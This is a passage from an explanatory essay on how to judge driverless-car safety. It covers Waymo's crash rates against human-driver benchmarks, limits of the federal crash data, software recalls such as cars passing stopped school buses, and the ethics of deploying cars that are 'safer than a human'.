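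Jang compared how often automated cars rear-ended another vehicle with how often they were rear-ended. Among human drivers, these two numbers are equal, since every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Among the more severe driverless crashes, the automated car rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was rear-ended, with an interval from 5 to 23.

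Abrupt braking could also explain a ratio this low. If driverless cars brake abruptly, other vehicles may hit them from behind more often, which would lower the ratio even if the cars were no better at avoiding the vehicle ahead. The institute's rates help test this explanation because they account for mileage. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, though the interval for the second figure just includes no difference. Abrupt braking may still cause some of these crashes, but it has not made Waymo's cars much more likely to be hit from behind than human-driven ones.

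Jang also found problems in the federal data that can mislead other researchers. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. The automated car was usually the one hit, often while stationary, so damage alone doesn't explain the difference. Companies also tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves after a minor impact, for example because a sensor is out of alignment. A study that treats towing as a sign of severity will therefore overstate how severe driverless crashes are.

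The crash descriptions may favour the companies, which write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, given only the descriptions, produced the same conclusion in seven of these. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result. The institute's researchers had to rely on descriptions to judge which vehicle did the hitting and which contributed most to a crash, so those findings deserve more caution than the overall rate.

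### Other robotaxis and Tesla's figures

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive or whether a human was driving during those miles. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates per mile.

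In the institute's sample, Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation and Waymo had 64, but without Cruise's mileage these counts don't show which record was better. The share of reported crashes serious enough for a police report was 35% for Cruise and 18% for Waymo, but Cruise's share would also be higher if it reported fewer trivial contacts. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used early mileage that companies had reported to California's regulator, about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. It found a higher crash rate for Cruise, though neither company had driven far enough for a precise comparison. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Zoox, another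 robotaxi developer, had ten reportable crashes in the institute's sample, and in one of them its car hit the other vehicle.

Tesla's published statistics cover supervised driving rather than driverless cars. The company compares how far its cars travel between crashes while a person supervises the driver-assistance software with the distance for US drivers as a whole. The count therefore leaves out every crash that the person prevents by taking over. Supervision can also create risks. According to IIHS, monitoring a partly automated car is monotonous, and many drivers trust such systems too much.

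Comparisons with a national average can also mislead because the roads and cars differ. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million on other roads, and drive the same distance on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. If people use an assistance system for 90% of its miles on freeways, its rate will be 1.3, about half the human average, even if the system prevents no crashes. Separate figures for freeways and other roads would remove this error, but not the effects of newer cars or human supervision. Waymo advises against comparing its own cars with a national average because crash rates vary so much between places.

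Miles between crashes can also make improvements hard to compare. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles reduces the crash rate by 50%, but an equal increase from 750,000 to 1 million miles reduces it by 25%.

Tesla also operates robotaxis. Calculating a crash rate for them would require driverless crashes and driverless miles from the same places, matched to local human drivers as described above. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless from supervised driving. They also want NHTSA to use the same injury scale and crash types as its other databases. They write that their own method, reading each description by hand, cannot keep up with the growing number of crashes.

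## Whether past crash rates predict the next software version and the next city

A crash rate describes miles that a fleet has already driven. Using it to justify further driving assumes that future driving will resemble those miles. In the formula from the first section, the failure rate is the sum of fail(x) × p(x) over all situations x. A software update changes fail(x), because the new version may crash where the old one did not. A new city, a new season or a faster road changes p(x). The confidence intervals in the previous sections account for neither change, so they would be just as narrow if Waymo replaced all its software.

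### Software releases in one pool

Waymo counts the crashes and miles of all its software releases together. Suppose a new release were no better than human drivers at avoiding serious-injury crashes, which they have 0.21 times per million miles. If it ran on the whole fleet for four weeks at 4 million miles a week, the pace that Waymo (2026) reports, it would have

16 × 0.21 = 3.4

such crashes, where earlier releases would have averaged 0.2. Together with the three crashes already on record, that makes 6.4 in 287 million miles, against 61 for human drivers. The published reduction would fall from 95% to about 90%, although the release had lost the whole advantage.

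Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups reduces statistical power, and that studies of automatic emergency braking routinely pool data from several manufacturers. To judge whether the next release is safe, Waymo relies on testing every candidate version against acceptance criteria before deployment.

The pooled figures give some evidence that crash rates are stable. The Arizona Daily Star reports that Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix over 68.6 million miles to the end of 2025. By June 2026 the rate was 0.56 over 92.1 million miles. The difference between the two records is about 12 crashes in the latest 23.5 million miles, or 0.51 per million. Rates of serious crashes look at least as stable. The reductions that Waymo published for December and June both imply a total of three serious crashes, so the latest 100 million miles apparently added none,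 while human drivers would have had about 21. Some recent cases may be missing because Waymo is still waiting for police reports.

Successive releases have performed similarly, but the number of releases matters more than the number of miles for predicting how the next one will perform. If 30 releases in a row had all been safe, the rule of three (3/n) would still allow up to one in ten future releases to be unsafe, no matter how far each of the 30 had driven.

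A company can also monitor each release separately. The table shows what it could detect from crash counts in the first four weeks at full scale, or 16 million miles.

| Type of crash | Usual count | Count at human rate | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a release with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 10.7 | 60 | 17 or more | 5% | nearly 100% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2 or more | 1% | 85% |
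| Death | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1 or more | 11% | 30% |

Injury crashes would quickly reveal a bad release. Even a release that only doubled Waymo's usual injury rate would have an 86% chance of setting off the alarm. Deaths are too rare to reveal a bad release. Injury crashes are also too rare when a cautious company first installs a release on a small part of its fleet. A tenth of Waymo's cars would have about 0.3 injury crashes a week at the usual rate and 1.5 at the human rate.

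Crash totals also do not reveal faults that affect only one kind of situation. If a new release always drove into overturned lorries, which a car meets once every 10 million miles, the expected number of crashes in four weeks would rise by only 1.6. But an engineer who read two reports of such crashes would notice the fault at once. Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for each release because Waymo's downloadable files break down mileage by location, not software version.

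### New cities, snow and freeways

Waymo's injury rate varies less across the five cities than the human rate does. It ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmarks range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is some reason to expect a similar rate in a sixth city. If the five were a random sample of cities, the rate in the next one would lie between about 0.34 and 1.3 with 95% confidence, and that whole range is below the lowest human benchmark.

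The cities in the comparison are not a random sample, since Waymo chose where to begin. None gets much snow, so neither side of the comparison includes driving in snow. Waymo has nevertheless expanded to Denver, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

Insurers have to put a number on this uncertainty, because they must set a price before a new city has any record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard insurance method that blends a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities. In its simplest form, the weight on the city's own rate is

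Z = Nτ²/(Nτ² + 1),

where N is the number of crashes in that city and τ measures how much cities differ. The rest of the weight, 1 − Z, goes to the average. A new city has no crashes on record, so Z is zero and the whole estimate comes from elsewhere.

Jang applied the full model to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weights on each city's own record ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even the estimates for established cities depended more on the average than on that record. The model also includes a term for each software release, because Jang treats every release as a sudden change in risk, and another for releases that do unusually well or badly in particular cities.

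The new-city estimates depend heavily on the model's prior assumptions, because data from four cities provide little information about a fifth. With a common default assumption about τ, the predicted range for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude. Jang narrowed it by assuming that cities and releases differ less. The model can also give more weight to cities with similar streets and traffic, but Jang's power analysis found that it would take about twelve cities to show that this improves the predictions.

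Expanding to freeways is a larger change than expanding to another city's streets. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where higher speeds make crashes more severe. Among the driverless-car crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 18% of those on roads with speed limits up to 25 miles per hour were serious enough for a police report, compared with 44% on roads with limits above 45.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. On 21 May 2026 it suspended them in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to improve how its cars handle construction zones, according to CNA's *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes*. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports Waymo's statement that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. This long record supports a claim about freeways only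 to the extent that a lane closure at 65 miles per hour resembles one on a city street.

In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo resumed freeway rides in the summer. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides in every market. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after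 they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic.

The freeway problem did not show up in crash statistics beforehand. Before the May pause, the federal data contained no Phoenix crash connected with freeway construction, and Waymo says the November encounters on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The DMV acted because cars were driving among road workers, and it did not wait for a worker to be hit. Judging whether the DMV was too strict would require knowing how often human drivers enter closed construction zones, which police crash records do not show.

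A fleet's good crash record in a city can also fail to predict how it will handle bad weather there. On 20 April, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain to avoid conditions in which fast roads were likely to flood, and it later recalled 3,791 cars. A month after the April incident, another empty Waymo stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there. Waymo's record in Atlanta to June still shows 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

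### One fault in every car

A fault in Waymo's software affects every car that runs it, while a bad human driver affects only the miles that person drives. In the recalls over school buses and flooded roads, the estimated share of cars with the defect was 100%.

The Poisson formulas in the previous sections assume that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate. Crashes caused by a fault that all the cars share can still meet these assumptions. If cars encounter overturned lorries at different times and places, the resulting crashes are independent, and the formulas hold for as long as the cars run the same release. The formulas fail when several cars encounter the same event at once, as in the closed construction zone near Burlingame.

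Another example is the February 2024 recall of 444 Waymo cars after two minor collisions in Arizona. Waymo said at the time that the two cars had hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other.

If crashes come in groups of k, the standard deviation of the count is √k times what the Poisson formula gives. The fleet in the first section had 12 crashes in 4 million miles, with an interval from 1.6 to 5.2 crashes per million miles. If those 12 crashes came from four incidents with three cars each, the interval would run from 0.8 to 7.7.

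The formulas also fail when a new release changes the rate for the whole fleet. Let m be the expected number of crashes in a release's first month, and suppose the true rate typically varies by a fraction c from one release to the next. The variance of the count is then

m + c²m²,

where the Poisson model has only the first term. With m = 10.7 and c = 0.3, the count typically varies by 43% of its average instead of 31%. A fleet ten times as large would reduce the Poisson figure to 10%, but the true figure would still be 32%. More cars average out bad luck on the road. They do not average out a bad release, because all of them run it.

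Because the cars share software, one correction can also reach all of them within days. The table lists earlier Waymo recalls. The figures for May 2025 come from the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025).

| Recall | Cars | What brought the fault to light |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two minor collisions |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles |
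| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passing stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car driving into a flooded section of road |
| June 2026 | Nearly 3,900 | Cars entering closed ramps and construction zones |

Collisions revealed the first two faults, but the other three came to light through dangerous or illegal behaviour.

### The school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

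Most of the fleet received this release in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in its cars passing stopped school buses and found the cause. They installed a correction in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, and the company filed the recall on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations, but no collisions, to the fault. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week at the time. The faulty release therefore covered roughly 16 million miles, as many as the hypothetical release above, and added no crashes of this kind to the statistics.

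NHTSA treated one car's behavior as evidence about the rest of Waymo's fleet because the cars share software. A video of one human driver would provide very little evidence about other drivers. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of one Waymo passing one bus, and concluded from the fleet's mileage and talks with the company that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo's vehicles kept passing school buses after the correction. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district's count had reached 23 by 23 January and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine incidents since the previous May.

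At least one of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the case, which occurred in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

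In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the correction. Austin had added only four cases by late January, so many others must have happened later or elsewhere, unless NHTSA is counting a different set. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. On this evidence, the November 2025 correction did not solve the problem, though later changes may have.

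Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than people do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer says human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. At that rate, people would commit roughly 200 violations for each of the 23 that Waymo's cars committed in about five months. Waymo's cars were better only if they did more than one two-hundredth of the driving near the district's buses. That seems unlikely, because the fleet had driven 21 million miles in Austin in total by June 2026, while the city's residents drive billions of miles a year.

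No child was hit in the 32 documented passings in the two cities, but with so few passings, the true share that end in a collision could still be as high as 9%.

### Two crashes that rates had not foretold

Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless-car programmes. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber later resumed testing on a small scale and sold the division in 2020. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit the pedestrian mentioned in the previous section and dragged her.

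Uber's earlier mileage could not have ruled out such a crash. Its test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles, and human drivers would cover that distance without a death about 97% of the time. Including the death, the 95% confidence interval for the cars' death rate runs from 0.8 to 186 per 100 million miles. This range just includes the human rate of 1.09, so these figures alone would hardly have been enough to show that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

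The NTSB's investigation found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who should have caught the mistake, was looking at a phone.

Cruise reported fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles. But Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is only 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a million miles provides almost no evidence about serious injuries.

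The crash exposed a fault in how the car behaved after an impact. The software mistook the collision for one from the side and pulled over as programmed, dragging the woman underneath. Nobody could have found this fault from crash rates, because another driver caused the first collision and the statistics include one serious-injury crash whether or not the car then moved. The federal data also depend on what companies choose to describe, and Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

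A crash count can be just as uninformative about a car that reacts well. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and she suffered minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If so, the car made the injury less severe, but it still counts as one injury crash. NHTSA is instead investigating how such a car should behave near a school when children are arriving.

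### Harms outside the crash count

Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze at dark traffic lights and blocked other vehicles during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained that driverless cars were obstructing fire engines and ambulances.

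Waymo's comparison does not count the harm to a patient when one of its cars delays an ambulance. That harm involves no contact between vehicles, and if it is recorded at all, it is in hospital records that do not mention the car. Human drivers block ambulances too, but without a count of how often, there is no benchmark for driverless cars.

Harms of this kind also come in large clusters. A fleet whose cars freeze at dark traffic lights can block many junctions when the city most needs its streets clear, whereas a human driver who freezes blocks one lane. An average per million miles would make such an event look minor.

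### Whether a proof survives an update

A proof about a network applies to one particular set of weights. The toy braking network provably brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more whenever the gap is 10 metres or less. If retraining changes its weight from 0.2 to 0.19, it brakes at only 3.8 metres per second squared at a gap of 10 metres, and the property no longer holds. An old proof therefore guarantees nothing about new weights, whereas an old crash rate is still some evidence about a similar successor.

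Engineers can repeat a proof before any car drives, whereas checking a new release by its injury rate takes weeks of driving and exposes the public to any fault in the meantime. The 186 questions about the aircraft-collision networks had a limit of 116 seconds each, so checking a retrained set would take at most six hours. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* proposes to shorten such checks by reusing the case splits from the old proof. For the large networks that drive cars, however, engineers have no full proof to repeat. If they rely on a perception contract, they must measure the network's errors again after every retraining, although they can use stored recordings.

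Proofs about the rules around the network stay valid after retraining. Such a rule could have prevented the school-bus fault. The cars had recognized the buses and were stopping or had already stopped, but then wrongly decided to move again. A separate guard with the rule "do not move while the stop arm is out" would have blocked that decision in every release, provided that perception continued to report the stop arm. Somebody would have had to write the rule and give it priority over the one about not holding up buses, but the law on school buses was already well known.

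The guard would not have helped on 12 January if it had relied on the remote assistant's answer, because that answer was "No" and the guard would have let the car proceed.

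## How "safer than a human" serves as a ground for deployment

Companies that want to put driverless cars on public roads argue from crash rates roughly as follows:

1. Driverless cars crash less often than human drivers.
2. Their miles replace miles that people would otherwise have driven.
3. Fewer crashes is what safety means.
4. Driverless cars may therefore go on the road.

A German government ethics commission gave this reasoning some official support in 2017. It held that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving, which engineers call a positive risk balance (reported in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, agree that a driverless car must achieve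 this but say it is not enough.

### Which human driver

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the areas it serves. Waymo explains that this comparison shows how its service changes the status quo, which is also how researchers evaluated earlier technologies such as automatic emergency braking. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that only just beats it may drive worse than a sober person. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash ten times as often as sober ones. The average rate is then

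0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18

times the sober rate. A fleet that crashes 10% less often than average would still crash 6% more often than sober drivers.

This choice matters less for Waymo. Even if leaving out impaired and distracted drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than that. Nobody can make the comparison exactly because, although police record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, no one records how many miles people drive drunk or while looking at a phone.

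Waymo avoids needing the missing mileage by comparing responses to individual dangers. It compares its driving software with a modelled driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". An engineer reconstructs a dangerous situation, simulates how this driver would respond, and compares that with the software's response. Waymo used this kind of comparison to claim that an attentive driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at a higher speed. Such a comparison can leave out what happened before the danger arose. If the modelled driver starts at the same speed as the driverless car, the comparison doesn't show whether a careful person would already have slowed down near a school.

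The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a legal standard instead, requiring the government to publish safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The new UN rules use nearly the same words, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

No crash database can supply this benchmark, because it describes how someone drives. An older UN regulation, number 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how engineers can define it exactly for one situation, when another car cuts in. The modelled driver in its guidance takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times gravity. At 15 metres per second, this driver covers about 17 metres before braking begins. If the modelled driver would avoid the crash, the automated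 car should too. It would be much harder to agree on such numbers for a careful driver near a school, a funeral procession or a burning building.

| Human standard | Data needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| All local drivers | Crashes and miles in the same areas | Unreported crashes |
| Sober, attentive drivers, as a crash rate | Crashes and miles by the driver's condition | No record of miles driven drunk or distracted |
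| NIEON | Reconstructed conflicts and a model of human responses | How often such a driver gets into conflicts |
| Careful and competent drivers | An agreed account of what they do in each situation | Few situations have one |
| Taxi and ride-hailing drivers | Their crashes and miles | No public data that others can check |

The comparison should also separate the effect of the automated driver from the effect of the car's other safety features. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a death rate 10% below average, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars would be even safer with a person driving. They call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of one safety feature offsets the harm another feature does. They cite an analysis in which early users of a supervised driving feature crashed an estimated 11% more often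 with it on than with it off. Waymo's advantage over newer human-driven cars, described earlier, makes a large subsidy unlikely for Waymo.

In a survey that Koopman and Widen cite, people said they would tolerate a self-driving car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but it would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. A poor choice of benchmark can create the smaller margin by itself. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the state's turnpike, so a car that only matched human drivers on the turnpike would look about five times as safe if it were compared with human drivers on the most dangerous roads.

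### Whether driverless miles replace human ones

Extra traffic can cancel out a lower crash rate per mile. Waymo's injury rate is low enough that it could add a lot of traffic before total injuries rose, as calculated earlier. But if a fleet were only 10% safer than human drivers, more than 90% of its miles would have to replace human driving before total crashes fell. A robotaxi that drives a fifth of its miles without passengers could not reach 90% unless it mostly replaced human-driven taxis, which also drive some miles without passengers.

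In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen point out that travelling by car is far more dangerous than travelling by mass transit. A robotaxi exactly as safe as a human-driven car would therefore increase deaths by attracting bus and train passengers, and the lost fares could weaken transit for everyone else. Waymo cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce total mileage. Both are predictions about how people will travel, and a crash rate per mile cannot show which is right. The UK Act addresses the total effect through a separate requirement that its safety principles aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

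### Who bears the remaining risk

A self-driving system can reduce total road deaths while raising the risk for one group. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die with the system, including 40 pedestrians. According to a European Commission ethics report that they cite, no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if total harm falls.

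A limit on pedestrian risk gives developers a reason to change the software or restrict where it drives, which they can usually do. If the only choice is between this system and none, the total number of deaths is a convincing reason to accept it, because rejecting it would save 20 pedestrians but result in 70 more deaths among people in cars.

Enforcing such a limit requires data about each group. Waymo's rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are each more than 80% below the human benchmark, but a smaller group could still fare worse. Suppose 1% of injury crashes involve road workers. Human drivers would then have had about ten such crashes over Waymo's miles. If Waymo's true rate were twice the human rate, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have an 84% chance of detecting the difference, provided crash reports identified the victims as road workers. For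 serious injuries, human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.6 such crashes, and the test would almost certainly miss a doubled rate.

Counts of incidents by neighbourhood need the same care. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents San Francisco's fire department reported happened near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district, and that few places in the United States have more emergency calls. The count therefore shows that residents bore a large share of the disruption, but not that the cars behaved worse there.

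A self-driving car can also lower the average harm while driving in a way that would be negligent in a person. Tesla once programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which led to a recall. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that this reduced rear-end crashes. Net safety would improve, but a pedestrian hit by such a car would be the victim of a deliberate breach of the law. Courts judge the facts of each case, and Koopman and Widen argue that saving a thousand lives does not excuse someone for a homicide.

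This argument applies more strongly to liability than to deployment. A surgeon with an excellent record must answer for a negligent operation but may still be allowed to operate. Similarly, a victim could win a case against a robotaxi company without ending its service. Negligence becomes a reason to stop the cars when it comes from the software, because every car will repeat it until the company changes the program. US regulators already treat such faults separately from the overall crash rate. NHTSA acted on the school-bus fault even though Waymo's rate was low.

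Koopman and Widen also object to leaving out crashes for which another driver was more to blame. In one example, an automated car turns left in front of a speeding vehicle because it predicts that the vehicle will turn off. The vehicle keeps going straight, and the automated car stops in its path. The speeding driver may bear most of the blame, but a defensive driver would have waited. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated cars to have fewer crashes than people in total, and also to cause fewer. A car that followed formal driving rules could cause fewer crashes than people do without having fewer in total.

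Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which net risk is only one. This definition includes harms that don't show up in the average, but it doesn't specify how many people may die because of a delay while a developer works to meet the last constraint.

### The case against waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves found no conditions under which waiting reduced deaths in the long term, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

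Their model takes assumptions about traffic growth, the spread of automated cars, their effect on travel, and the safety of both kinds of car, and calculates deaths for each year. Leaving out changes in travel, its basic logic is

lives saved in a year = D × s × q,

where D is the number of deaths there would be without automated cars, s is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and q is the fraction by which they are safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 scenarios in detail.

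| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety advantage at that time | 10% | About 90% |
| About 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves so many more lives because people start buying the cars 20 years sooner. Hardly any of the difference comes from the 10% safety advantage. With 37,000 deaths a year, roughly the US figure for 2016, cars that are 10% safer and drive 2% of all miles save 74 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles save about 26,600.

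Early release did better in the long term in all 500 scenarios. This is less surprising than it may seem, because even the most permissive policy admits only cars that are already safer than the average driver, so additional early miles save lives unless they harm later progress. The model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions. Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) states explicitly that the model does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve.

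One of these assumptions is that wide use makes the cars improve faster. Developers can also learn from test fleets, simulation and recordings of human traffic, and the more they learn that way, the less early sales speed up progress. Another assumption is that someone can recognize a car that is 10% safer. Showing that its death rate is 10% lower would take about 55 billion miles, by the method in the earlier section on mileage. A regulator could not distinguish such a car from one that is 10% more dangerous, and Kalra told RAND that no accepted method existed for checking whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

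Defenders of early release can answer that a mistake would cause few deaths at first. If self-driving cars drove 2% of all miles and were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would add 74 deaths a year, which is small compared with the later benefit. But early release would expose people on the road today to extra risk, without asking them, for the benefit of people in the future. Koopman and Widen call this trade ethically controversial, and the benefit also depends on the cars improving as planned.

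A serious crash could also set the technology back. Kalra warned that a backlash might stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time, and she thought the right policy was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". The Uber and Cruise crashes later showed that one event can end a programme. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and says he had no influence on the research.

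Waymo uses the RAND study to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology. But its own injury figures would satisfy the policy that requires a 75% improvement. So the dispute over whether a 10% improvement is enough matters more for companies with newer systems, whose safety is also harder to measure.

### Deciding before crash data exist

Driverless crash data exist only after release, so a company first has to predict how the car will perform and persuade itself, and sometimes a regulator, that the prediction is good enough. Waymo says its published crash comparison does not establish what is "safe enough". It makes that judgement using its safety framework and safety case.

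The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk, according to company slides (Victor, 2021). Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) divides hazards into architectural ones, such as a failed sensor; behavioural ones, such as turning in front of traffic; and operational ones, which arise during the service. For behavioural hazards, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) separates acceptance criteria by how severe a crash could be and by whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one. This prevents good results in minor conflicts from making up for poor results in potentially fatal ones.

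In 2025, Waymo published twelve criteria for approving a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes them as guidelines for deployment. The evidence before release comes from simulation, closed courses and public roads. Waymo says it uses so many criteria because no single metric or method can evaluate the safety of an automated vehicle (reprinted in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025).

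Testing on a closed course shows how the car handles dangers that engineers stage. On public roads, a human test driver takes over when something seems wrong, which prevents some crashes and so leaves them out of the count. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. In 6.1 million miles, Waymo counted 18 actual collisions or contacts and 29 simulated ones, so counting only the actual ones would have missed more than half.

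Statistics enter when engineers combine such results into a predicted risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a calculation like the failure-rate formula from the first section, with severity added:

risk = Σ (exposure × probability of a crash × severity),

where the sum runs over all scenarios in the operational design domain, and exposure is how often the car meets each one. Like the simulated crash rates described earlier, the result leaves out any scenario that engineers have not thought of, which is why Waymo also examines individual events instead of relying only on totals.

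Proof has the smallest role. Engineers could use it to verify a rule in the layer that checks trajectories, but Waymo has not published a proof that its driving networks meet a specification.

Waymo's Safety Board gives final approval after receiving a recommendation from the readiness review. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring after release to check whether the car meets the metrics used to approve it. Waymo argues that a good crash record builds confidence in this process, including when it approves new areas. The argument has some force, because the process has approved many releases that crashed less often than human drivers, which supports using it to predict crashes. But it also approved the software that drove past school buses, onto flooded roads and into closed freeway lanes. The recalls of that software show that the process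 can miss specific dangerous behaviours that rarely lead to a crash.

Outsiders also have no common standard for judging such a case. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine that a car is ready. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) offers one exact criterion. The framework requires

k × (system's injury rate) < human injury rate

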